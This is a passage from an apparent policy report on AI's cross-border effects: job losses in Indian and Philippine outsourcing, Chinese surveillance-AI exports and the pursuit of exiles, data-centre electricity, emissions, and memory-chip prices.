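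Four quarters after the contract review, technical hiring was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower in the firms' home countries. The Indian estimate is too imprecise to show whether hiring there rose or fell, since it is consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a third. The data show no sign that Copilot moved hiring to India, and no good evidence that India bore more than its share of the cuts.

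Freelancers are easier to study because the platforms record every job a client posts. They also tend to work for clients in other countries. On Freelancer.com, many employers are in rich countries and most workers are in poorer ones, with 28% of workers in India alone, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compared job posts on a leading platform for work that ChatGPT could plausibly do with posts for more manual work. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for the more manual work. Posts for image work fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

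Besides losing orders, freelancers may be paid less for the work that remains. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Twenty-one used AI in their work, sixteen thought it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen were in both groups. One said the freelancers he knew used to have an unwritten rule against designing logos for less than five dollars, but people had started designing them for one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and only then AI and template services such as Canva.

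Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which each freelancer uses AI to stay ahead, but competitors and clients have it too, so everyone works faster and prices fall. This mechanism is plausible, but Hasan's 30 interviews, mostly with students, can't show how common it is. Some freelancers adapt. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that AI has replaced a substantial amount of routine freelance work, but also finds signs that clients now ask for more complex tasks.

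Canva, an Australian company that sells worldwide, also illustrates a different route. A café owner in Dhaka who once paid a local designer for a menu can now make one with Canva's software. The designer then loses a local customer to a cheaper import, rather than losing an order from the country that developed the technology. Suppliers can lose customers in third countries in the same way.

Production can also move back to rich countries. Firms put factories abroad because labour was cheaper there, which matters less if a machine can do the work at home. The evidence on this goes back further for industrial robots than for AI. *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) compared parts of Mexico whose exports faced more competition from American robots between 2004 and 2014 with parts whose exports faced less. One more robot per thousand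 American workers, about twice the actual increase in that decade, lowers growth in exports per worker from Mexico to the United States by 6.7%.

Yet they found no overall fall in Mexican wage employment. Manufacturing jobs declined in areas where people did the kind of work robots do, and increased in others. Marius Faber's *Robots and Reshoring* (2020), which covers 1990 to 2015, finds that American robots considerably reduced employment in the Mexican areas most exposed to them. Both studies show that automation in one country affected workers in another, but they differ on how well Mexico absorbed the effect.

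### Call centres

If AI were destroying offshore work, the losses should appear first in call centres. Sellers (2026) recalls in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted customer support would be "totally gone".

Some evidence supports Altman's view. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put the world's call-centre workforce at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Revelio, which tracks employment, has quarterly figures going back to 2009, and only the latest eight show a smaller workforce than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release they have stalled or fallen while other office work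 has kept growing.

A month later, the economist J.C. Punongbayan described nearly the opposite in the Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The Philippines should be among the countries most exposed to job losses from AI, but its contact centres and related business services added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of nearly 4%, and now employ 1.68 million people.

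The number of customer service jobs worldwide can fall while one country's share of them rises, and this seems to be part of what happened. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). American companies may be automating some calls and sending more of the rest to cheaper countries. AI can help them move calls abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that labour becomes easier to trade across countries when language is less of a barrier. An early translation tool on the shopping site eBay raised exports by 17.5%.

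The two counts also cover different jobs and periods. Revelio counts call-centre workers, while the Philippine figure, reported in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026), also includes other outsourced business services. The Philippine figure comes from an industry association, which has an incentive to present the industry favourably. It shows growth in 2025, whereas Revelio's steepest fall came in its most recent quarter.

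A growing industry can still be losing jobs to AI, as Punongbayan himself points out. He cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems that support workers solved per hour by 15%. At that rate, 87 people could handle the calls that used to take 100. If lower costs bring in 20% more calls, the employer needs about 104 people. Employment has risen, but the total of 1.68 million can't show whether the extra calls would have come without the assistant, in which case the employer would have needed 120 people.

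The wider Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed 1.9 million people in 2025, shows signs of strain. Its revenue grew by 9.2% and its employment by 8.2% in 2023, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox*. The forecasts for 2026 are 5.3% and 3.6%. The main industry body had hoped for 2.5 million workers by 2028 but now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million, so the industry could be smaller than it was in 2025. Punongbayan sees the cut partly as a correction of an unrealistic target, which would have required growth of 9.6% a year. He also mentions proposals in Washington to discourage companies from sending calls abroad, which may be deterring clients for reasons unrelated to automation.

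AI appears to have slowed the growth of offshore call centres somewhat, and so far the people losing jobs appear to have been disproportionately in rich countries. Revelio found that only 10.8% of workers who leave call centres in middle-income countries for another job move into technical support, software and similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

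### A thousand support jobs

Suppose an American bank automates 1,000 support jobs, 300 in the United States and 700 in the Philippines. The American workers earned $40,000 a year and the Filipino workers $8,000, and all of them are out of work for a year. The external share, or the part of the total harm that falls abroad, depends heavily on how harm is measured. It is 70% if measured by jobs lost, but about 32% if measured by wages lost.

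| What is counted | Harm at home | Harm abroad | External share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | 300 | 700 | 70% |
| Lost wages, everyone out of work for a year | $12 million | $5.6 million | 32% |
| Lost wages, Americans out of work for only six months | $6 million | $5.6 million | 48% |
| Jobs lost, if all 1,000 had been at home | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The number of jobs lost probably reflects hardship better than the dollars lost, because $8,000 may be a family's entire income in Cebu, just as $40,000 may be in Ohio. American unemployment benefits don't change the table, since American taxpayers pay for them, but they spread the loss among many people. The Filipino workers don't get that protection.

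A government that counts only effects on its residents will tend to worry less about automating offshore work than domestic work. Its residents lose $40 million in wages if all 1,000 jobs are at home, but $12 million if 700 of them are abroad. In both cases, the bank's savings go largely to American shareholders and customers.

The effects on jobs cross borders. In this example, between a third and two thirds of the harm falls on foreigners. But the harm is a price effect, which reaches outsiders only through markets, and such effects don't count against a nation's claim to decide alone. The bank has stopped buying a service from the Philippines. It could have done so because a firm in Kenya offered a lower price or because its customers no longer phoned, and few people would say that the Philippines should have a say in either.

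If Congress adopted the American proposals against offshoring and required banks to answer their calls at home, the same 700 Filipinos would lose the same jobs. Filipinos could fairly call the law selfish. It might also break a trade agreement, which would give them a stronger complaint because the United States would have gone back on a promise. Without such a promise, it is hard to see why losing the work to software should give them more of a say than losing it to Americans.

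### How the gains divide

Trade losses are easier to accept when the losers share in the gains. Estimates suggest that most countries will gain something from AI, though very unequally. *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Cerutti and colleagues (2025), models the world economy using each country's mix of industries, readiness to use AI and access to the technology. It estimates that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation in poor countries would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

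Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, made similar estimates for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and included trade between them. In their central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person, depending on the country. Over ten years, that would make people about 1% to 10% richer than they would be without AI. Countries that are slow to adopt AI still benefit from cheaper imports made with it, but in the long run they need to adopt it themselves to stay competitive.

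These models describe a technology that is changing faster than anyone can measure, so their exact figures deserve little trust. Their general finding that poor countries gain but still fall further behind is more believable. Falling behind in this way does not mean that other countries' success harms them.

National averages can still hide people who lose outright. Cheaper imported software does little to help a Bangladeshi designer if that software has driven down the price of logos. Disruption may also reach developing economies before productivity gains do, partly because of gaps in digital access, according to a joint paper on 135 countries by the World Bank and the ILO, the United Nations labour agency.

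### When a poor country loses its way up

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz give the strongest reason to think these price effects differ from those of ordinary trade. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), they argue that AI could reverse the gains poorer countries made over half a century by joining the world economy.

Poor countries have abundant labour and grow by selling the products of that labour to richer countries. According to *AI could keep poor countries poor*, every country that has sustained rapid growth since 1950 did so through exports. If technology lets rich countries do without this labour, the main thing a poor country has to sell loses value, and the whole nation can become poorer even as the world becomes richer. AI may also concentrate profits in rich countries by favouring a few dominant firms, most of them based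 there. A government could tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but no government can do this for the whole world.

The argument is strong because it undermines the usual reassurance about trade, that people who lose one market can move into another. A country that loses its garment orders to a neighbour can try electronics, but if machines undercut human labour in garments, electronics and call centres at once, it's not clear which industry the country should try next.

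The prediction may be wrong. The Philippines is still adding call-centre workers four years after ChatGPT's release. In theory, the effect depends on what AI can do. Ide and Talamas (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, modelled a world in which people in an advanced economy specialise in solving difficult problems, people in an emerging economy do routine work, and the advanced economy has all the computers that run AI. If AI can do only routine work, it replaces some of the work the emerging economy used to sell, and that economy's most knowledgeable people move into problem-solving. If AI can solve difficult problems, it adds to the advanced economy's capacity for problem-solving, which relies on routine work. This would increase demand for routine workers in emerging economies and reinforce the existing pattern of trade, as IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring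 of global knowledge work?* explains.

That is somewhat reassuring, but Korinek and Stiglitz could still be right. The economic model assumes that AI has one level of knowledge at a time, and a bank that can buy both an advanced AI model and a cheap one may not need to send routine work abroad. The Philippines' record is also short, and most of it predates AI agents that could handle long tasks without help.

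Even if they are, it doesn't follow that poor countries should have a say over whether rich ones automate, since they never had a right to the orders. Korinek and Stiglitz propose development policies and reforms to global economic rules that would share the benefits more widely, which seems the right sort of remedy. A rich country that has gained from decades of cheap foreign labour, and then no longer needs it, has good reason to open its other markets, help pay for the transition and let poor countries use the technology cheaply. These duties concern what it does with the gains, so it can fulfil them while still deciding for itself whether to automate.

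Countries that lose out may be unable to protect their workers alone. In Ide and Talamas's model, an emerging economy that bans autonomous AI within its own borders does little for its lower-skilled workers and harms its most knowledgeable ones. A worldwide restriction would shift some of the benefits towards lower-skilled workers. Poor countries therefore stand to gain from bargaining with rich ones over AI, even though they have no veto.

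### When the effect begins

Research and training put very few people out of work. Job losses begin when someone uses a model in place of a worker. This can happen as early as internal use, if the developer uses its model to test software instead of paying a foreign contractor. Most losses begin when the model is sold at home. A domestic subscription to Heron is enough for the phone company in the example to cut its order from Cebu, or for a client in Texas to stop hiring a writer in Dhaka.

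Export controls can't prevent these losses, because nothing has to be exported. The United States could stop them only by forbidding its own firms to automate or by ordering them to keep buying from abroad. The effect is therefore uncontained, though it doesn't count against the nation's claim. Competition from AI services like the one in the Dhaka café occurs only if the product is sold abroad or released openly. A government could prevent it by keeping the product at home, but the café owner would then pay more for the menu.

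Prices can fall before any work has been automated. One of the Bangladeshi freelancers, whom Hasan calls Israt Jahan, sells online marketing. When she asks clients why they are offering less than usual, they say they could do the job with AI, though they haven't done so and perhaps couldn't.

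## Surveillance of a country's own residents

On 16 November 2026, the Hong Kong police switched on facial recognition across SmartView, the city's network of street cameras. According to Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, the police say that officers will review whatever the software flags and that they will keep personal data for no more than six months. The local police hold the footage, and most of the people in it live in the city. Tourists may be filmed too, but anyone arrested because of a false match will usually be a resident.

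Surveillance therefore looks even more contained than job losses, though it can do far more harm. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) found the same architecture of surveillance and control in Tibet, the Uyghur region, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The finding is based on more than 300,000 government and company purchasing records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). As in the Dutch benefits scandal, the harm is grave but falls inside the country. For example, a Uyghur who stops going to the mosque because of the cameras is harmed inside China.

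Surveillance of residents can also involve other countries. According to Kondi's report, the agencies buy through networks designed to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls, so other governments have already tried to keep some of the equipment from them. China also exports surveillance technology, which its police work at home helps to produce.

### From police footage to commercial products

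A facial recognition system needs many images of the same faces from different angles. Shops and phone makers have some, but a police force with street cameras has far more. A firm hired to analyse the police footage can use the images to train its software, then build products for other customers from the same software. In 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang, in north-eastern China, ordered a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm with that experience is well placed to sell a shopping centre a system that recognises returning customers.

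Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether this happens. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 police and other security contracts involving these firms, and 1,095 of the firms won at least one.

Firms that win police contracts may be better than firms that don't, so the economists compared only firms that had won them. Some got their first contract in a place with many high-resolution cameras per resident, and others in a place with few. Both groups gained money and official connections, but the first probably gained much more footage. Over the next three years, the first group produced about two more commercial software products per firm than the second. The economists found no sign that the two groups' output was diverging before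 the contracts.

The number of cameras stands in for the data each firm received, which could not be observed. A computer model also sorted the products by type of customer, with about 72% accuracy. Still, the firms with more footage produced more software for government too, so it is unlikely that they had just moved engineers from one kind of work to the other. David Yang's explanation, in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), is that a firm can use one algorithm in several places at once, so it doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of work.

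Political unrest adds to the demand. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched the contracts with 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in China between 2014 and 2020. They found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. The technology also seems to have reduced unrest. The economists tested this using weather conditions that make protests more likely whatever the politics. These conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought a lot of AI. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no such difference.

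Firms whose first police contract followed a period of unrest produced about ten more products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were commercial. These firms were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms hired by other public bodies in places with as much unrest.

It is fairly well established that police data improve a firm's products, but the evidence that police contracts turn many firms into exporters is much weaker. Only 1% of the firms with these contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021, and since no more than 1,095 firms can have held one, that is a dozen or so exporters at most. Still, a few large exporters would be enough to carry the technology abroad.

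### Who sells surveillance AI to whom

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest count of the trade. Drawing on company websites and news reports, it counts 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China sold the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among "smart city" deals, which cover urban camera networks and similar systems, China had 158 and Germany came second with 124.

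China's share of all the deals was therefore only about 15%. The German company Bosch supplied security equipment for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau, and Brazil's federal police bought Israeli technology to pursue drug smugglers. China differs from other suppliers in who its customers are.

| Average number of deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
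|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies buy more surveillance AI overall, largely because they are richer. After adjusting for wealth and distance, and comparing AI with other advanced technologies such as robots, the economists found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. They found no such pattern in American exports.

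Policy could be part of the reason. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the Digital Silk Road, a Chinese programme to build technology and influence overseas. But countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. Restrictions by American firms don't explain much either. Three of the 23 American firms in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) restricted such sales, but the Chinese pattern already existed in a weaker form before the first of them did so in 2018.

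These figures count announced deals. The price is known for only about one in twenty, so a small office system may count as much as cameras for a whole capital. The figures also stop in 2021, and more recent evidence consists of individual cases. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes police cameras displayed at an international expo in Beijing in June 2026. Their makers say the cameras measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". The claim about motivation is doubtful, but a false reading could still get someone detained.

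The best-documented recent exporter of surveillance systems is Geedge Networks, whose founder, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's system of internet censorship. In September 2025, activists published a large leak of the company's files. Geedge had supplied censorship and surveillance systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, while running test projects in Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu to improve the systems, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

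The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* explains that Geedge can send foreign clients new features in software updates after a sale. A method for finding people who use a virtual private network (VPN), a common way to get around censorship, could therefore go from a trial in Xinjiang to the police in Myanmar without a new contract.

European companies were also involved in the business, according to reporting collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). One of them, the French group Thales, replied that it had no role in the surveillance function of Geedge's product. In Pakistan, Geedge replaced a Canadian supplier, Sandvine.

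Pakistan's change of supplier shows that one country may achieve little by refusing to sell. A harm that Canada declines to assist may happen anyway with Chinese help, which weakens the case that a Canadian ban would protect Pakistanis. The effect is still containable, because every exporting country can withhold its own products and later updates. Nor is a Canadian sale solely Canada's own business, because Canada would be responsible for assisting the harm even if another supplier was available.

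### Whether the buyer's consent is enough

Exporting countries can argue that nobody forced Pakistan to buy. A choice remains self-regarding if the others it affects freely consent, and a government signed each of these contracts.

A government that orders surveillance cameras from another country can't complain to that country when they work as intended. But the residents being watched didn't sign the contract, so their government's agreement is a defence of the sale only if the government can consent for them.

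A country's surveillance of its own residents can sometimes be treated as an internal matter. Suppose a city council in Denmark buys a camera system from a German firm. Newspapers report the price, and residents can challenge the system in court or vote the council out. Some will still hate the cameras, but people who share a city have to decide such things together, and the council has a fair claim to speak for them.

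Myanmar's military government has no such claim, since it took power in a coup in 2021 and imprisoned the elected leaders. People there could avoid Geedge's system only by giving up the internet. That isn't a reasonable way to decline, because they are entitled to read the news and write to their families without being watched.

Most buyers fall between Denmark and Myanmar. A government's claim to consent on its residents' behalf is least believable when they are protesting against it, and Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation above normal, the chance of a purchase rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, but neither mature democracies buying from China nor autocracies buying from the United States showed the same pattern.

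Countries that bought surveillance cameras during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. The economists think a government determined to tighten control may well both buy cameras and undermine elections, so they don't conclude that the cameras caused the decline.

A country that exports surveillance systems already decides who can buy them, and its decision affects the people watched whether or not it considers them. Judging how a buyer is likely to use a product is part of selling weapons, and it seems no more presumptuous for a system built to track dissidents. The objection that this makes exporters the judges of foreign governments is serious when applied to a blanket ban, because rich countries might then refuse poor ones the tools they use themselves to find murderers and missing children.

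How responsible a seller is depends on what it could foresee. A company that sells a web filter to a security agency knows roughly how it will be used. The developer of Heron, the imagined general-purpose model, may not know that a ministry is using its subscription to read prisoners' letters. If the developer finds out and does nothing, its responsibility becomes much closer to the filter company's.

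### Pursuing critics in other countries

Emigrants and exiles often keep writing about the country they left, and its government can read what they write. Reading public posts is not very intrusive in itself. It used to be laborious because someone had to read thousands of messages, identify the people behind pseudonyms and write a report. Language models can do much of this work cheaply and in many languages.

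anoni.net's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) describes operations in which state-linked organisations, contractors and spyware companies used Anthropic's Claude models to build and run surveillance. Anthropic disrupted the operations between January and July 2026 and reported them that September. It classed some of the cases as transnational repression, a government's pursuit of its critics in other countries. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital spying, responded by urging AI companies to notify the people targeted and preserve the evidence.

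OpenAI found a related case in which users asked ChatGPT to help design a tool for monitoring online opinion and collecting "harmful" content from "key persons", according to CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* (2026). AI companies cannot detect such use when a government runs an open-weight model on its own computers, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total.

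Governments pursued critics abroad before AI surveillance existed. In May 2026, an American jury convicted Lu Jianwang, a New York resident, of acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government. Prosecutors said that a contact in China's Ministry of Public Security had asked Lu to help find a pro-democracy activist living in the United States, according to *China's Surveillance State is Going Global* (Why You Should Care newsletter, 2026). Lu had helped to run what prosecutors called an undeclared police station in Manhattan. The Chinese government says that such places were community service centres. Once somebody has located an exile, police at home can also visit the exile's parents, and can then use even the cameras in the parents' street to threaten the exile.

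An exile living in New York is under the protection of American law, though their home government might argue that exiles are still its citizens and that watching them is a domestic matter. Citizenship does carry some obligations across borders. For example, Americans abroad still file US tax returns. But a state that wants to arrest someone in New York can ask for extradition, and secretly tracking the person avoids the court that would hear the request.

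Border controls could not stop a government from using AI to surveil its exiles, because no product has to leave the country. But the government can avoid this effect completely by leaving exiles alone, which makes it different from the spread of carbon dioxide. Pursuing them is a deliberate act against people in another country, so a country's right to decide its own affairs does not justify it.

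### Foreigners' data in domestic hands

Data also flow into China. Geedge's staff manage some clients' systems remotely from there, and researchers who studied the leak found that the company shared data on those countries' internet users with students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Global Voices. A Chinese student could therefore have used data about a Kazakh who had never heard of Geedge in a research project. The Kazakh government presumably agreed to the remote management, but again this is not the consent of the people affected.

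Democracies hold foreigners' data too, and in larger quantities. Section 702 of the American Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States without a warrant for each person. In 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no adequate way to challenge such surveillance in court. American law protects foreigners less than it protects Americans, and foreigners can't vote to change it.

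Users of an American email service chose it, and some knew the risk, but the people they correspond with may not have made any such choice. AI raises the stakes for both groups, because an agency that could once read only a small sample of the messages it held can now search and summarise nearly all of them.

The most advanced countries aren't necessarily the most dangerous for a foreigner's data. Recorded Future's *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape* rates the risk to travellers as probably greater in a country with modest technology but strict control of the internet and few legal limits on collecting data. A visitor can at least stay at home or leave the phone behind, but neither precaution would have helped the Kazakh, whose data went abroad without them.

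### Whether human rights make all surveillance an outside matter

This report has so far counted cameras that only watch residents as domestic. Human rights lawyers may well object that privacy is a universal right, so its violation anywhere is everyone's concern. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects everyone against "arbitrary interference with his privacy", and Recorded Future also cites a 2022 UN General Assembly resolution on unlawful and arbitrary surveillance.

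The objection has a basis in treaty law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights recognizes the right of peoples to self-determination in Article 1 and protects privacy in Article 17. A government that relies on the first article can't easily dismiss the seventeenth as foreign meddling. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. The covenant still applies in Hong Kong, where it came into force under British rule and China agreed to keep it, so the UN committee that monitors the covenant can ask about SmartView.

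International law also lets states complain about some wrongs that did not harm them. In 2022, the International Court of Justice allowed The Gambia to proceed with a case accusing Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar argued that The Gambia was not specially affected. The court ruled that every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in seeing the others comply with it.

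That judgment helps to answer the objection. The Rohingya were the victims, and The Gambia didn't have to claim that the killings had injured Gambians. It could bring the case because Myanmar had made a promise to all the other parties about how it would treat people in its own territory. In the same way, a government that spies unlawfully on its residents wrongs those residents, and other states may hold it to its promise even if the spying hasn't affected them.

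The distinction affects who can settle a complaint. A country that suffers a cross-border harm can accept compensation and drop the matter. Foreign governments should not settle a complaint that belongs to Hong Kong's residents, and they should care a great deal about what those residents want. The harm is domestic, but foreign governments can still criticise the surveillance, take in people who flee, and refuse to sell the cameras.

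### Which decisions reach outsiders

Collecting police footage, training software on it and selling the system to the home police affect almost nobody abroad. The tools start to affect foreigners when a firm sells them abroad or releases them openly. A government could let its police use facial recognition and still forbid the firm to export anything trained on police footage. The firm would lose some business, and its foreign customers would have to find another supplier.

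A security agency can start tracking exiles much earlier, at the internal-use stage, as soon as it has a model that can read their posts. Tracking can also begin when another country decides to sell its AI. The operators Anthropic caught didn't need a national AI industry, because they could use an American company's service until the company closed their accounts.

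## Energy, emissions, hardware prices and investment

Training a facial recognition system requires machines that take up land and use electricity and water, even if the system never leaves the country. The chips in those machines often come from foreign factories. Heron, the imagined model, would therefore have effects abroad even if the company deleted it on the last day of training.

### Electricity and water near the data centre

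A data centre's noise and power lines mostly affect people in the same country. The local burden can be large. In Ireland, data centres used 23% of metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2025* from the country's Central Statistics Office (CSO). That was more than the 18% used by urban households. Total consumption rose by 8,386 gigawatt hours over the decade, and data centres accounted for 6,423 of those, or about 77%. The figures cover every kind of data centre, so some of the growth came from uses other than AI, such as photo storage and office email.

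Irish authorities have a good deal of control over these effects because they can refuse new connections and decide who pays for new power lines. The International Energy Agency (IEA) explains in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a large, steady customer can lower electricity prices where a grid has spare capacity but may raise them where supply is tight. Many of Ireland's data centres serve users elsewhere in Europe, so Irish residents bear some of the strain for the benefit of people abroad. But their government agreed to host the data centres and taxes the companies that own them.

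Effects on the grid cross a border when two countries share a grid. The Republic of Ireland has a single wholesale electricity market with Northern Ireland, which is part of the United Kingdom. If demand in Dublin pushes up the wholesale price, a bakery in Belfast pays more for electricity, but this is only a price effect. A fault at a Dublin data centre that cut the bakery's power would be a direct effect. According to the IEA, an AI data centre's power use can swing by more than half within a second, so engineers have to guard against such faults.

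Rivers can also carry the effects of water use across borders. In February 2026, communities in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, protested over data centres' water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Singapore has a treaty right to draw water from the Johor River until 2061. If Malaysia let data centres take water promised to Singapore, it would break a treaty obligation. But the protesters lived in Johor, and a shortage there would usually hurt them first.

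### Carbon dioxide

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 in 2030, or roughly 3% of the world's electricity. According to AFP's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), generating their power released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year as of 2025, compared with 41.6 billion tonnes from all sources in 2024. Data centres therefore accounted for about 0.4% of emissions. In 2025 the IEA expected their emissions to reach 300 million tonnes in 2035, but it has since raised that projection to about 350 million.

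No single country's data centres can account for more than that 0.4% of world emissions. Slides from the IEA (2025) show that data centres are concentrated in a few large economies. The United States has the most, and if it produces 45% of data-centre emissions, that is about 81 million tonnes a year, or 0.2% of the world total, with AI responsible for only part of this.

Nearly all of the harm from those 81 million tonnes falls on other countries. If climate damage fell evenly on everyone, about 96% of it would fall outside the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. For Ireland's emissions, the share abroad would be 99.9%. The real shares may be higher, since warming tends to do the most damage in hot, poor countries.

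In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage worldwide. By that estimate, emissions from American data centres do about $15 billion of harm a year, and people abroad can't decline their part of it. A defender of national choice could say that 0.2% of global emissions is too little to count as significant harm, but any source of carbon looks small if one divides the total finely enough.

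Outsiders therefore have a claim about carbon rather than AI, because a tonne emitted by a data centre does the same damage as a tonne emitted by a cement works. They would have no such claim against a country that ran Heron on nuclear power or closed a coal plant to offset the added emissions. Coal supplied about 30% of data centres' electricity in 2025, according to AFP, so there is plenty of room to cut emissions.

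AI might also reduce emissions elsewhere. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI, such as tuning industrial processes, could save 3% of the world's final energy use by 2035 if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them. But economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%, so AI could increase or decrease energy use overall. Any emissions cuts would offset the harm from AI's own emissions better than most of its other benefits do, because a tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in India makes up for a tonne emitted in Texas.

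Companies can also move emissions by building data centres abroad. The preprint *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* estimates that 247 projects shifted 21.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1.78 billion litres of water use across borders in their first year, enough to breach the legal duty to prevent harm to other countries. These figures are hard to trust because the preprint gives a typical difference of 348 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt hour, while even a coal plant emits about one. If "kilograms" should be "grams", the totals are still inconsistent, because the carbon total implies about 61 terawatt hours of electricity and the water total implies fewer than four.

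### Memory chips and gas turbines

AI companies buy their equipment on the same world markets as everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) of the US Federal Reserve found that prices had surged for memory chips and some other goods that data centres need. Software prices also rose, and together these increases were large enough to raise headline US inflation.

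The worst shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside an AI chip. It developed over about six months up to spring 2026, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers make this memory in largely the same factories as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, so when they switch production to the fast kind, ordinary memory becomes scarcer.

Everyone who buys a device containing memory pays part of the cost of the AI boom, and people who buy cheap devices may be affected most. Suppose the memory in a $100 phone costs $15 and the memory in a $1,000 phone costs $60. If memory prices double and manufacturers pass on the whole increase, the price of the cheap phone rises by 15% and that of the expensive one by 6%. A student in Nairobi could then spend a larger share of her income on the increase than the programmers who use AI models.

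The extra money goes to the memory makers, the largest of which are in South Korea and the United States. More broadly, the AI boom has changed the prices of what countries sell relative to what they buy, which benefits some countries and hurts others, according to *AI and the global economy* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026). The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to an International Monetary Fund report covered in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). These two countries' plans therefore have a large influence on what everyone else pays.

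The IMF expects the strongest growth in countries that supply AI hardware and don't depend heavily on imported energy. Energy importers with little part in the technology boom, many of them poor, face the worst conditions, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Their difficulties come mainly from expensive oil after the war in the Middle East, rather than from AI.

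Power equipment is scarce too. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), which also lists transformers among the bottlenecks. A utility in Ghana that needs a turbine to end blackouts may have to wait behind a data centre in Texas. The delay could do more harm than a higher price would, but it is still a price effect, like the lost call-centre contracts in Cebu, because the utility has only lost its place to another customer.

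### Where the investment goes

The benefits of this spending also cross borders. The United States now spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of that increase, or roughly $340 billion a year.

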